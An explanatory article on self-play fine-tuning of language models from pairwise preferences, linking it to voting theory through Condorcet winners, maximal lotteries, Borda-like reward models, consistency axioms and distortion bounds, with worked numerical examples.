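# Self-play fine-tuning of language models towards a Condorcet winner or maximal lottery

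## Pairwise preferences, fine-tuning and self-play

Self-play fine-tuning trains a language model on comparisons between its own answers. The model writes several answers to the same question, a judge picks the better one in each pair, and training makes the frequent winners more likely. The method draws on game theory and on voting theory, which has long studied how to choose among options when only the majority's preference between each pair is known. Under ideal conditions, the procedure leads to a choice that no alternative beats on average. If one answer beats every other (a Condorcet winner), the choice is that answer. Otherwise it is a maximal lottery, a random draw among several answers with fixed probabilities.

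A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, the model builds a response one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far, and draws one. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn. For any prompt x, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses y, written π(y | x), which researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) call a policy. The distribution is too large to write out as a table. Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), so there are roughly 10⁵¹ possible responses of only ten tokens.

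A model first learns to predict the next token in a large collection of documents. That teaches it a lot about language but little about which response a person would want, so developers then fine-tune it, adjusting its probabilities with smaller, more targeted data. Some of this data consists of example answers to imitate, and the rest consists of comparisons between answers. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, someone asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment, and the data contains a polite draft, a curt suggestion to cite being busy, and a label marking the polite draft as better.

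### From comparisons to a score

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how well the learner did, but no one has a formula for how good an email is. Modern reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) goes back to 2011, when two groups independently proposed inferring the goal from comparisons between behaviours (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). It is often easier to tell which of two answers is better than to grade one alone, since a score of seven out of ten has no fixed meaning from one question to the next. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) bases its training method on this advantage of comparisons.

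There is some evidence that the choice between pairwise verdicts and absolute grades matters in training. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, once with each, using the same reward construction. The pairwise version averaged 63.0 across four benchmarks, and the version trained on grades averaged 57.9. The same judge model supplied the training verdicts and marked the benchmarks, so the gap is stronger evidence that comparisons convey that judge's preferences than that people would prefer the answers.

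Standard RLHF collects comparisons and then turns them back into scores. Developers train a scalar reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, r. The Bradley-Terry model connects these numbers to the comparisons:

P(a ≻ b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

Here P(a ≻ b) is the win probability, the chance that the judge prefers response a to response b. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, much as with chess ratings. For example, a poor, a fair and a good answer might have scores 0, log 2 and log 9, numbers taken from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024). The exponentials are 1, 2 and 9, so the fair answer beats the poor one with probability 2/3, the good one beats the poor one with probability 9/10, and the good one beats the fair one with probability 9/11. Training searches for the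 scores that make the judge's recorded verdicts most probable.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the probabilities of the model, called the policy, to raise the average score of its responses. Without a constraint, the policy may drift towards odd text that the reward model overrates, so developers subtract a penalty, of strength τ, for distance from a reference model, usually the model from which training started. They measure this distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's, averaged over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy puts weight on responses that the reference model would rarely give.

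The best policy under this trade-off multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/τ), then rescales the results to sum to one. When τ is large, the policy stays close to the reference model, and as τ shrinks, nearly all the probability goes to the top-scoring response. Practical algorithms only approximate this policy because no computer can sum over every possible response. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that separating the reward model from policy training lets developers examine the reward model before they rely on it and train the policy on prompts for which nobody compared answers.

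### Three people, three answers, no score

The weakness is the assumption that a single number per response can represent all the information in the comparisons. Munos and colleagues give a small counterexample in which three people rank three answers to the same prompt.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | C | A | B |
| Person 2 | B | C | A |
| Person 3 | A | B | C |

A randomly chosen person from the three prefers A to B with probability 2/3, since persons 1 and 3 both rank A higher. B beats C and C beats A with the same probability, so the preferences form a cycle. A reward model would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible with a single score for each. The cycle appears only when we pool the three people's answers, since each person's own preferences are consistent.

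If developers train a reward model on such data anyway, the scores depend on how often each answer appears. If all three appear equally often, the best-fitting scores are equal. If A makes up half of the sampled responses and B and C a quarter each, C gets the top score because it is often compared with A and usually preferred. If B is the most common answer instead, A gets the top score, even though the three people's preferences are the same. Munos and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the Bradley-Terry formula cannot reproduce the preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on the policy that produced the data.

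Policy training then magnifies accidental differences in score, because an option with a slight lead can end up with almost all the probability. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this with three options and three groups of simulated raters whose pooled preferences formed a cycle. Policies trained on a learned reward typically ended up choosing one option nearly always, instead of the balanced mixture that the cycle calls for. Their self-play method produced almost exactly that mixture. Neither the example nor the experiment shows how common cycles are when people or models judge real responses, and without cycles the case against using a single score is much weaker.

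### The self-play loop

Swamy and colleagues assume access to a preference oracle instead of using a score. The oracle picks the better of two responses, and it can be a group of people, a model trained on human comparisons, or a language model with a suitable prompt.

1. Draw several responses to one prompt from the current policy.
2. Ask the oracle to compare them in pairs.
3. Compute the share of its comparisons that each response won.
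4. Use that share as the reward, and adjust the model so that frequent winners become more likely and frequent losers less likely.
5. Go back to the first step with the updated policy.

Swamy and colleagues experimented on simulated robots and small abstract problems rather than language models, but recent work on language models uses the same elements. Shen and colleagues draw eight responses per prompt, compare all 28 pairs, and calculate the share of its seven comparisons that each response wins, counting a tie as half a win. They do this separately for each of three to five criteria, which takes 84 to 140 judgements per prompt if each request covers one criterion, and then merge the shares into one reward by a more elaborate rule than a plain average. Cao and colleagues instead split the responses randomly into separate pairs and have each pair judged twice with the order swapped, because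 a judge may favour whichever answer it reads first. If the two verdicts contradict each other, they drop the pair. Eight responses then need only eight judgements, but each response faces just one opponent, which may be unusually strong or weak.

When every pair of responses in a group is compared, each comparison is worth exactly one point, so the average share of points is always one half, regardless of the group's quality. A response gets an above-average reward only if it beats more than half of the other responses, which also come from the current model.

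So the standard rises as the model improves. In the example of the poor, fair and good answers, suppose the policy gives the poor one 80% of the time and the other two 10% each. A fair answer wins about 60% of its comparisons against responses from this policy, so training makes it more likely. Later, the policy gives the good answer 70% of the time, the poor one 20% and the fair one 10%. The fair answer now wins only about 31% of its comparisons, so training makes it less likely. The oracle's preferences between the answers haven't changed, but the policy's responses have become harder to beat. Swamy and colleagues compare this changing reward to a curriculum that advances the learner in small steps.

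An alternative to self-play is to train against a fixed opponent, such as the starting model. Once the policy beats that opponent nearly every time, it learns little from further wins. Munos and colleagues trained models both ways to summarise text and had PaLM 2, a large Google model, compare the summaries. The self-play model beat the one trained against the starting model 78.9% of the time. This fits the argument, but they used the same untuned settings for all the game-based methods and say they do not aim to show that any one method is superior. Against a conventional RLHF model, the self-play model won 48.9% of the time, about even.

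### The loop as a game

Rock-paper-scissors shows where the loop might settle. A player scores 1 point for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. The two players' scores always add up to 1, which makes this a two-player constant-sum game. A player who always shows rock is easy to beat with paper. Against a player who chooses each move at random with probability one third, rock, paper and scissors all score ½ on average, so no strategy can beat that player in the long run. When both play this way, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. A pair of strategies with this property is a Nash equilibrium.

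In the language-model version of this game, the moves are responses and the oracle takes the place of the rules. Each player picks a policy, a response is drawn from each, and a player's payoff is the probability that their response wins. The two payoffs add up to 1 because P(a ≻ b) + P(b ≻ a) = 1. In the cycle of the three people, the equilibrium is to give A, B and C a third of the time each, since any answer then wins exactly half its comparisons against the mixture. With the poor, fair and good answers, the equilibrium is always to give the good one. Swamy and colleagues point out that whenever a single score explains the preferences, the equilibrium coincides with the policy that maximises that score. In principle, then, nothing is lost by aiming at the equilibrium from the start.

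Solving a game usually requires training two learners against each other, which tends to be unstable and, with large models, means holding two of them in memory. The preference game treats both players alike, so two copies of a model that start identical and learn by the same rule receive the same rewards and stay identical. A single model can therefore train against itself, which is called self-play.

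The loop may not settle at the equilibrium, even if each policy beats the one before it. If a policy mostly plays rock, training promotes paper, then scissors, then rock again. Something similar happened when Swamy and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with preferences arranged in a ring, so that each direction lost to the next one round. As training went on, the robot's finishing position kept moving in full circles. Averaged over the whole of training, its positions covered the ring evenly, as the equilibrium requires, but at any given moment the policy was still moving around the ring.

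This makes success hard to recognise. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, studied Direct Nash Optimization, a method of this family whose exact mathematical update always produces a policy that beats its predecessor at least half the time. The practical version loses this guarantee because it uses a limited number of samples, and ratings instead of true win probabilities. Even if every policy did beat its predecessor, the sequence could be going in circles, as in rock, paper, scissors. In their main experiment, the win rate of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct against OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% over three rounds, with GPT-4o also supplying the training ratings and judging the outcome. That measures progress against one opponent, whereas an equilibrium policy must win at least half the time against every possible opponent. *Efficient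 Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) stresses that the payoffs needed to check this can be learned only through costly queries to the oracle. These results therefore don't show whether the loop reaches a policy that no alternative beats.

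## Condorcet winners and maximal lotteries as the target

To say exactly what it means that no alternative beats a policy, take one prompt and a finite list of possible responses, or options. The preference matrix has a row and a column for each option, and the entry in row a and column b is the win probability P(a ≻ b). Subtracting one half from an entry gives the margin:

m(a, b) = P(a ≻ b) − ½

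Option a beats b if the margin m(a, b) is positive, and the two tie if it is zero. Because P(a ≻ b) and P(b ≻ a) add up to 1, m(b, a) = −m(a, b), and every option ties with itself. Voting theorists usually define the margin as the share of voters who prefer a minus the share who prefer b, which is twice the margin used here. The factor of two changes none of the results below.

A Condorcet winner is an option c with m(c, b) > 0 for every other option b. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet held that a vote should select such an option whenever one exists. An option that beats or ties all the others is a weak Condorcet winner.

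### Five voters and three colours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people name their favourite colour. Two rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last.

| | Against red | Against green | Against blue | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 1.0 | 0.4 | 7 |
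| Green | 0.0 | – | 0.4 | 2 |
| Blue | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | 6 |

Blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. Borda's rule picks red instead. The rule gives two points to each voter's first choice, one to the second and none to the last, so a colour's score is the number of head-to-head votes it wins. Red wins 7 of its 10, including all five against green. Without green, blue would beat red under Borda's rule too.

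Borda's rule also rewards dishonesty here. If the three blue supporters falsely put red last, the scores become blue 6, green 5 and red 4, so blue wins. A rule that always selects the Condorcet winner picks blue when they answer honestly.

### Why reward models follow Borda

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that standard reward-model training, which learns scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, ranks options in the same order as Borda's rule. They define an option's Borda score as its average win probability against all the options.

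The proof is short. At the scores r that fit the comparisons best, every option a satisfies

Σ_b P(a ≻ b) = Σ_b exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) + k·r(a)

Both sums run over all the options, and k is a positive constant that depends on how strongly training penalises large scores. The left side is the total of a's actual win probabilities, which is its Borda score up to a constant factor. The right side is the total the model predicts, plus a small correction. For fixed scores of the options in the sum, the right side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every option a, so an option with a higher Borda score must have a higher learned score.

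In the colour example, with no penalty and every pair compared equally often, the best-fitting values of exp(r) for red, blue and green are in the ratio 1.36 : 1 : 0.29. The fitted model gives red a 58% chance of beating blue, although only 40% of voters prefer red to blue. A policy trained to maximise the score would answer "red".

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a model that can assign any score to any option, and a loss that penalizes large scores. The penalty is mostly a technical condition that ensures a best fit exists even when one option wins every comparison. Uniform sampling matters more, because in practice the compared responses usually come from a language model that produces some far more often than others. If both responses in each pair come from the same policy, then by a similar argument the scores follow each option's win rate against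 that policy. This explains why the top score in the previous section's three-person cycle went to whichever answer usually beat the most common one.

Swamy and colleagues instead compare reward-model training to choosing the Copeland winner, the option that beats the most others. In their example, every comparison is either unanimous or an exact tie, so Copeland's rule and Borda's rule agree. The two rules differ in the colour example, because blue beats two colours and red beats only one. The learned scores there match Borda's rule.

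### From a single winner to a lottery

When there is no Condorcet winner, every option loses to some other option or at least ties with one. A lottery, which picks option a with probability p(a), can still avoid losing on average. It is a maximal lottery if

Σ_a p(a) · m(a, b) ≥ 0 for every option b

In words, a response drawn from p wins at least half the time against any fixed response b. It also wins at least half the time against any lottery q, because its win rate against q is an average of its win rates against fixed responses.

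The existence of such a lottery follows from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. Write m(p, q) for the average margin when one player draws from p and the other from q. The theorem states that

max_p min_q m(p, q) = min_q max_p m(p, q)

This common value, v, is the largest average margin that the first player can guarantee and the smallest to which the second player can limit the first. Since m(q, p) = −m(p, q), both players face the same problem, so the largest average margin that the second player can guarantee is also v. The two players' margins add up to zero, so limiting the first player to v guarantees the second player −v. Hence v = −v, and v = 0. A lottery that achieves the maximum on the left therefore guarantees an average margin of at least zero, which makes it a maximal lottery.

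Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, can find the maximal lottery for a matrix of moderate size. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix. The matrix for all the responses a language model could write is far too large for this method, but self-play can approach the lottery without the full matrix.

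There is usually only one maximal lottery. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015), it is unique whenever an odd number of voters rank the options without ties, and preference profiles with several maximal lotteries are negligibly rare. The simplest exception is when there are only two options and they have equal support, which makes every lottery maximal. Something similar may happen with language models. If two paraphrases tie with each other and have the same win probability against every other response, moving probability from one to the other doesn't change the policy's win probability against any opponent, so many policies are equally good solutions.

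If there is a Condorcet winner c, the maximal lottery always picks it. An opponent who always plays c against a lottery p has an average margin of Σ_b p(b) · m(c, b). Since m(c, c) is zero and m(c, b) is positive for every other b, this sum is positive unless p(c) = 1. No opponent has a positive average margin against a maximal lottery, so if p is maximal, p(c) must be 1. Conversely, if a maximal lottery always picks the same option, that option beats or ties all the others, so it is at least a weak Condorcet winner.

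### When no single answer wins

The Smith set, a less demanding idea than the Condorcet winner, is the smallest non-empty set of options in which every member beats every option outside the set. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member, and in a three-way cycle all three options belong to the set. The Smith set always exists, because the full list of options meets the condition if no smaller set does.

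Maximal lotteries never pick anything outside the Smith set. Suppose a lottery p sometimes does, and let q be the lottery that draws from p repeatedly until the result lies in the set. (If p never picks a member, let q always pick one particular member.) When p's draw lies in the set, q's draw has the same distribution, so the two tie on average, and when p's draw lies outside, q's draw beats it. So q beats p overall, and p cannot be maximal.

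Maura-Rivero and colleagues use the Smith set to answer the objection that no single text is likely to beat every other possible text. They suggest that for a request to summarise the French Revolution, there may be a group of good summaries that a majority prefers to anything outside the group, even if people disagree about which is best. This is less reassuring if the group is large, and the Smith set may contain nearly everything if a long chain of narrow majorities connects good answers with bad ones.

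The maximal lottery can exclude options that are in the Smith set. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) describes 100 delegates who choose among four budget proposals. A beats B by 70 votes to 30, B beats C by 55 to 45, and C beats A by 55 to 45. D loses to both A and C by 90 to 10 but beats B by 55 to 45, and that single win puts D in the Smith set with the other three. The maximal lottery assigns probability 1/6 to A, 1/6 to B, 2/3 to C and 0 to D.

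It is unclear how often the target would be a single response. Brandl and colleagues cite strong evidence that most political elections have a Condorcet winner, but elections offer few candidates. They describe a simulation with 15 voters and a standard spatial model of opinion, in which a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options and 59% of the time with 50. A language model chooses among far more than 50 responses, so a Condorcet winner would be even less likely if this trend continues. Outside politics, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) report in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* that problems without a Condorcet winner arise regularly when systems learn from comparisons. Even without a Condorcet winner, the lottery need not spread its probability widely. Brandl and colleagues report that maximal lotteries used fewer than four options on average in simulations with up to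 30.

### Solving a cycle, with and without margins

Suppose a beats b with probability 0.6, b beats c with probability 0.7, and c beats a with probability 0.8. The margins over one half are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The maximal lottery must include all three options. If it included only two, the one that beats the other would get all the probability, but the third option beats that one.

When a maximal lottery includes an option, it must tie with that option exactly. Otherwise the lottery would beat one of its own members without losing to any, and so have a positive average margin against itself, which is impossible. This gives one equation for each opponent:

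- Against a: 0.3 p(c) − 0.1 p(b) = 0
- Against b: 0.1 p(a) − 0.2 p(c) = 0
- Against c: 0.2 p(b) − 0.3 p(a) = 0

In the solution, p(b) is three times p(c), and p(a) is twice p(c). Since the probabilities add up to 1, p(a) = 1/3, p(b) = 1/2 and p(c) = 1/6. Each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. For example, b has the highest probability because the margin between c and a, 0.3, is the largest.

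Strangely, improving an option can make the lottery pick it less often. If c's probability of beating a rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and the other probabilities stay the same, the solution becomes 2/7 for a, 4/7 for b and 1/7 for c. The probability of picking c falls, while the probability of picking b rises because b loses only to a.

No group of people with consistent rankings could produce these win probabilities. A person who ranks the three options can agree with at most two of the three preferences in the cycle, so the three probabilities add up to at most 2 in any such group, and here they add up to 2.1. When the preference oracle is a trained model or a prompted language model, the sum can exceed 2. Maximal lotteries still make sense then because they are defined using only the preference matrix. Brandl and colleagues also note that their consistency results hold when individual voters have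 cyclic preferences.

The same cycle has a different solution if only the direction of each majority matters. Replacing every positive margin with 1 and every negative margin with −1 turns the game into rock-paper-scissors, whose solution gives each option a probability of 1/3. With the actual win probabilities, this even mixture wins only 46.7% of the time against b, so it is not a maximal lottery when the margins count. The target therefore has two versions, one that uses the margins and one that uses only who wins, which agree when there is a Condorcet winner but can differ in a cycle.

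Self-play rewards each response according to its win probability, so its target is the margin version. If the oracle always gives the same verdict on the same pair, every margin is ½ or −½, and the margin and majority-only versions are the same. When developers collect several votes on each pair but keep only the majority verdict, a 51% preference is recorded the same way as a 99% preference, so training targets the majority-only solution.

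### One idea under several names

Germain Kreweras proposed the majority-only version in 1965. Peter Fishburn arrived at the idea independently in 1984 and studied it in more detail. He allowed any odd function of the margins (one that changes sign when the margin does), which covered both versions. His definition also allows cubing the margins, which would change the solution of the cycle above to about 22% for a, 75% for b and 3% for c. Economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists later rediscovered maximal lotteries or close variants of them, according to Brandl and colleagues.

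The idea appeared in machine learning as the von Neumann winner. Dudík and colleagues study dueling bandits, a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks two actions and sees only which one wins. Earlier methods mostly assumed that a Condorcet winner exists. Dudík and colleagues instead use the von Neumann winner, a lottery that wins at least half the time against every action, and show that it is the same as an optimal strategy in the zero-sum game. They use the margins, so the von Neumann winner is the margin version of the maximal lottery.

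They also extend the definition to cases where the best action depends on a context, such as a search query. A policy now picks an action for each context, and a von Neumann winner is a random mixture of policies that wins at least half the time, averaged over contexts, against every policy in a given class. If the class contains every possible policy, an opponent can choose its best reply in each context separately, so the winner must be a maximal lottery in every context that can occur. With a smaller class, the winner may do badly in some contexts as long as no policy in the class can exploit this without losing at least as much elsewhere. This matters for a language model because it uses the same parameters for all prompts and may be unable to represent a maximal lottery for each one.

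Swamy and colleagues call their target the "minimax winner", and the name invites confusion. Along with Kreweras and Fishburn they cite Paul Simpson (1969) and Gerald Kramer (1973), whose names voting theorists attach to another rule that is also often called minimax. The Simpson-Kramer rule selects the single option whose worst defeat is smallest:

- Simpson-Kramer rule: the option a with the largest value of min_b m(a, b)
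- Maximal lottery: the lottery p with the largest value of min_b Σ_a p(a) · m(a, b)

In the cycle with margins 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the worst defeats are 0.3 for a, 0.1 for b and 0.2 for c. The Simpson-Kramer rule always picks b, while the maximal lottery picks it half the time. The two rules can even pick entirely different options. Suppose a, b and c form a cycle in which each win has a probability of 0.65, and a fourth option d has a win probability of 0.45 against each of them. The Simpson-Kramer rule selects d because its worst defeat is the smallest. The maximal lottery never picks d and gives the other three a probability of 1/3 each.

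### Merging groups and adding near-copies

Voting theorists often justify a rule by showing that it is the only one with certain properties. Brandl and colleagues justify maximal lotteries this way, using two properties.

Population-consistency requires that if two separate groups of voters would both choose the same lottery, that lottery must also be a valid choice for the merged group. Maximal lotteries satisfy this because the margins of the merged group are a weighted average of the margins of the two groups, so a lottery with no negative average margin in either group has none in the merged group. Swamy and colleagues see this as useful for developers who want to reuse and combine preference datasets.

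The majority-only version lacks this property. Suppose that in one group a beats b with probability 0.6, b beats c with 0.55 and c beats a with 0.55. In a second group of the same size the cycle is reversed, so a beats c with 0.6, c beats b with 0.55 and b beats a with 0.55. If only the majority winner of each pair counts, a, b and c each get probability 1/3 in both groups. But in the merged group a beats each of b and c with probability 0.525, so it is the Condorcet winner and gets probability 1.

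Options are clones, or variants of one another, if every voter ranks them with no other option in between. Composition-consistency requires that replacing an option with several clones leaves the probabilities of all other options unchanged, and that the clones share the replaced option's probability in the proportions the rule would give them if they were the only options. Cloning-consistency is a weaker property that requires only the first condition.

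Red and green in the colour example are clones in this sense, since all five voters put green directly below red. With red and blue alone, blue wins. Adding green makes red win under Borda's rule but leaves the maximal lottery entirely on blue. Dudík and colleagues say Copeland's rule has a similar problem. They consider resistance to clones crucial because a large class of policies may contain many identical ones. It matters for language models too, because they can phrase one answer in many ways.

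Brandl and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries are the only rule with both population-consistency and composition-consistency, and that no deterministic rule has both. The proof assumes that the outcome is unique for nearly all preference profiles and does not jump when preferences change slightly, that any mixture of two acceptable lotteries is also acceptable, and that the rule selects the unanimously preferred option when there are only two. They also show that cloning-consistency can replace composition-consistency if the rule must select Condorcet winners.

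These properties rule out some simple alternatives. Random dictatorship, which picks a random voter's favourite, is population-consistent and resists clones. But in the colour example it would choose "red" two times in five, even though blue is the Condorcet winner. Cubing the margins fails population-consistency.

The original theorem describes an electorate only by the proportions of voters with each ranking. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, extend it to finite numbers of individual voters. They also find that the theorem requires an infinite list of conceivable options. If the list is finite but has five or more options, another rule can satisfy both properties and sometimes also accept lotteries that are not maximal. For finite lists the theorem holds only approximately, meaning that any rule with both properties stays close to the maximal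 lotteries.

### Which independence property holds

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a collective ranking can meet three conditions. The collective ranking must respect unanimous preferences (Pareto optimality), no single person may dictate it, and its ordering of a and b must depend only on how individuals rank a and b (independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA).

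Brandl and Brandt (2017) avoid this result by allowing lotteries as outcomes and dropping the requirement that collective preferences be free of cycles. They show that with at least five options, exactly one method that treats all voters equally satisfies their versions of Pareto optimality and IIA. Under this method, the group prefers lottery p to lottery q whenever m(p, q) is positive, and the maximal lotteries are those to which the group prefers no other lottery. The theorem also requires each person to prefer whichever lottery is more likely to produce the better result in a direct comparison, so the method cannot take into account how strongly someone prefers one option to another.

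Their form of IIA requires that, for any subset of the options, the collective preference between two lotteries over that subset depend only on individual preferences between lotteries over it. The collective preference meets this condition because m(p, q) contains only margins between options that p or q might pick. Maximal lotteries violate a stronger form, which applies the condition to every convex set of lotteries.

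Neither Arrow's condition nor this version guarantees that removing c preserves the ratio of a's probability to b's. In the cycle with margins 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the lottery picks b with probability 1/2, more often than a. Without c, a beats b with probability 0.6, so the lottery always picks a. Removing an option can therefore change the relative probabilities of two others if the lottery gave it positive probability.

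Brandl and colleagues show that a maximal lottery remains maximal when options it never picks are removed, and that a lottery that is maximal on each of two overlapping lists is also maximal on the combined list. In the budget example, withdrawing proposal D does not change the result. The colour example is so favourable to maximal lotteries because green has a probability of zero and so cannot affect the result.

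Different definitions of IIA also explain why two claims about standard RLHF seem to contradict each other. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that standard RLHF violates IIA, because adding green changes the winner from blue to red. Other researchers say that it satisfies IIA, but they mean a condition from R. Duncan Luce's theory of choice, which requires that the ratio between the probabilities of two options not depend on which other options are available. Maximal lotteries violate Luce's condition, as the cycle shows.

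### The preference game for language models

Maura-Rivero and colleagues connect this theory to fine-tuning by treating a language model's policy as a lottery over all responses up to some maximum length. The length limit makes the number of options finite. They prove that the policy with the best guaranteed result in the preference game is the maximal lottery of the people whose preferences define the game. This result applies to the game that Munos and colleagues use only without the KL penalty, because the equilibrium with the penalty is in general not a maximal lottery.

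The theorem allows for people who are indifferent. Let N(a, b) be the share of people who strictly prefer a to b, and E(a, b) the share who like both equally. The payoff for playing a against b is

N(a, b) + ½ E(a, b)

Everyone prefers a, prefers b or is indifferent, so N(a, b) + N(b, a) + E(a, b) = 1. Rearranging gives

N(a, b) − N(b, a) = 2 [N(a, b) + ½ E(a, b)] − 1

The left side is the difference in vote shares that defines the maximal lottery, and the bracket on the right is the payoff of the game. Doubling all payoffs and subtracting 1 does not change which policy has the best worst case, so both problems have the same solution.

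The half point for indifference is essential. Without it, each response would score zero against itself, because everyone is indifferent between identical responses. Suppose 60% of people prefer a to b and 40% prefer b to a. The policy with the best worst-case expected score would then play a 40% of the time and b 60%, even though a is the Condorcet winner. Munos and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring P(a ≻ b) + P(b ≻ a) = 1, which means every response wins half its comparisons with itself.

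Preference datasets often record only which response someone picked, with no way to declare a tie. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that this is harmless if indifferent people choose at random, because they then split evenly between the two responses. Developers need to randomise the order of the responses to guard against a bias towards the first one. The recorded choices then lead to the same maximal lottery as data that includes ties, provided the people who made them are representative of the population whose preferences are supposed to count.

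## Deciding whether a maximal lottery is wanted

Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider maximal lotteries well suited to language models, since the policy is decisive where a majority is clear and varied where people disagree. But the case for them rests on head-to-head votes, which leave out things developers may care about, such as how much each person gains. It is better for developers to decide before training whether they want a maximal lottery, because a better algorithm only brings the model closer to the target they picked.

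### Small gains for 51 people, large gains for 49

Suppose 51 people gain 1 from answer A and nothing from B, while 49 people gain 10 from B and nothing from A. If everyone votes for the answer they gain from, A wins by 51 to 49, so the maximal lottery always gives A. The total gain is then 51, whereas B would have brought 490. A reward model trained on the same votes also scores A higher. Any method that uses only these votes has this problem, because the votes would be the same if the 49 people gained only 0.1 each from B.

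Some would reply that this is how voting should work. Nobody has a reliable scale for comparing one person's gain with another's, and anyone asked to report a gain has a reason to exaggerate it. Counting each person once avoids both problems, but it sometimes means picking A.

Another reply is that real choices are noisy, and the noise contains information about intensity. People who barely care often pick either answer, while people who care a lot nearly always pick the same one. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, model this by giving each user a utility u between 0 and 1 for every answer. The user prefers a to b with probability

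σ(β · (u(a) − u(b))), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to one person at a time. The number β measures how reliably choices follow utilities. With β = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the one they value more 99% of the time. If the two values differ by only 0.1, this falls to 62%.

If we divide all gains by ten to fit the example into this model, A's overall win probability is 0.51 · σ(0.1β) + 0.49 · σ(−β). At β = 5 this is 32%, so B wins and the lottery always gives B, the answer with the larger total gain. A wins only if β is above about 39, at which point even the people with little at stake pick A 98% of the time.

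This reply depends on who is judging. A language model that always returns the same verdict on a pair provides no such noise, and developers who keep only the majority verdict discard it. The statistical model also assumes the same β for everyone. In reality β varies, so a careful judge would count for more than a hasty one with the same utilities.

### How much average utility the lottery can lose

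Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by distortion. For each possible population of users, they divide the highest average utility that any policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy that a method produces. The distortion is the largest such ratio over all populations, and a distortion of 1 means no loss. The table gives their results for unlimited data and large β. Nash learning means training for the equilibrium of the preference game, and a KL limit is a cap on the policy's distance from the reference model.

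| Method | Without a KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| Standard RLHF | at least about β, at most of order β² | can grow exponentially with β |
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least about β/2 | at least about β/2 |

Without a KL limit, Nash learning produces the maximal lottery. The lottery's exact distortion is (β/2) · (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)), which is 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.53 at β = 5. At β = 5, the lottery achieves at least 39% of the best possible average utility for any population of users.

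Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a compact version of the proof. For one user, the margin of a over b is σ(βd) − ½, where d is the difference in utility. As d rises from 0 to 1, this curve starts with slope β/4 and gradually flattens. It therefore lies below a straight line with slope β/4 and above the straight line that joins its two ends, which has slope σ(β) − ½. Applying the upper line when a is better for the user and the lower one when b is better gives, in both cases,

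σ(β · (u(a) − u(b))) − ½ ≤ (β/4) · u(a) − (σ(β) − ½) · u(b)

Now average over all users, with a drawn from the maximal lottery p and b from the policy q that has the highest average utility. Writing U for average utility,

m(p, q) ≤ (β/4) · U(p) − (σ(β) − ½) · U(q)

The left side is at least zero, because no policy beats a maximal lottery. Rearranging gives U(q)/U(p) ≤ (β/4) / (σ(β) − ½), which equals the exact distortion above. The right side is the ratio of the two slopes, so per unit of utility, a slight preference can move the margin that many times as much as a strong one.

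No method can do better in the worst case if each user supplies only one comparison. Let β = 5 and suppose that about 2.5% of users value answer a at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The exact size of the minority can be chosen so that every pair of answers splits the votes evenly. Answer a then has about 2.5 times the average utility of any other answer, but no method can identify it from the votes. Several comparisons from the same user might make that possible. Gölz and colleagues show that, even then, the limit still applies to any method that gives an answer losing to all m − 1 others a probability of at most 1/m. Both Nash learning and RLHF meet this condition.

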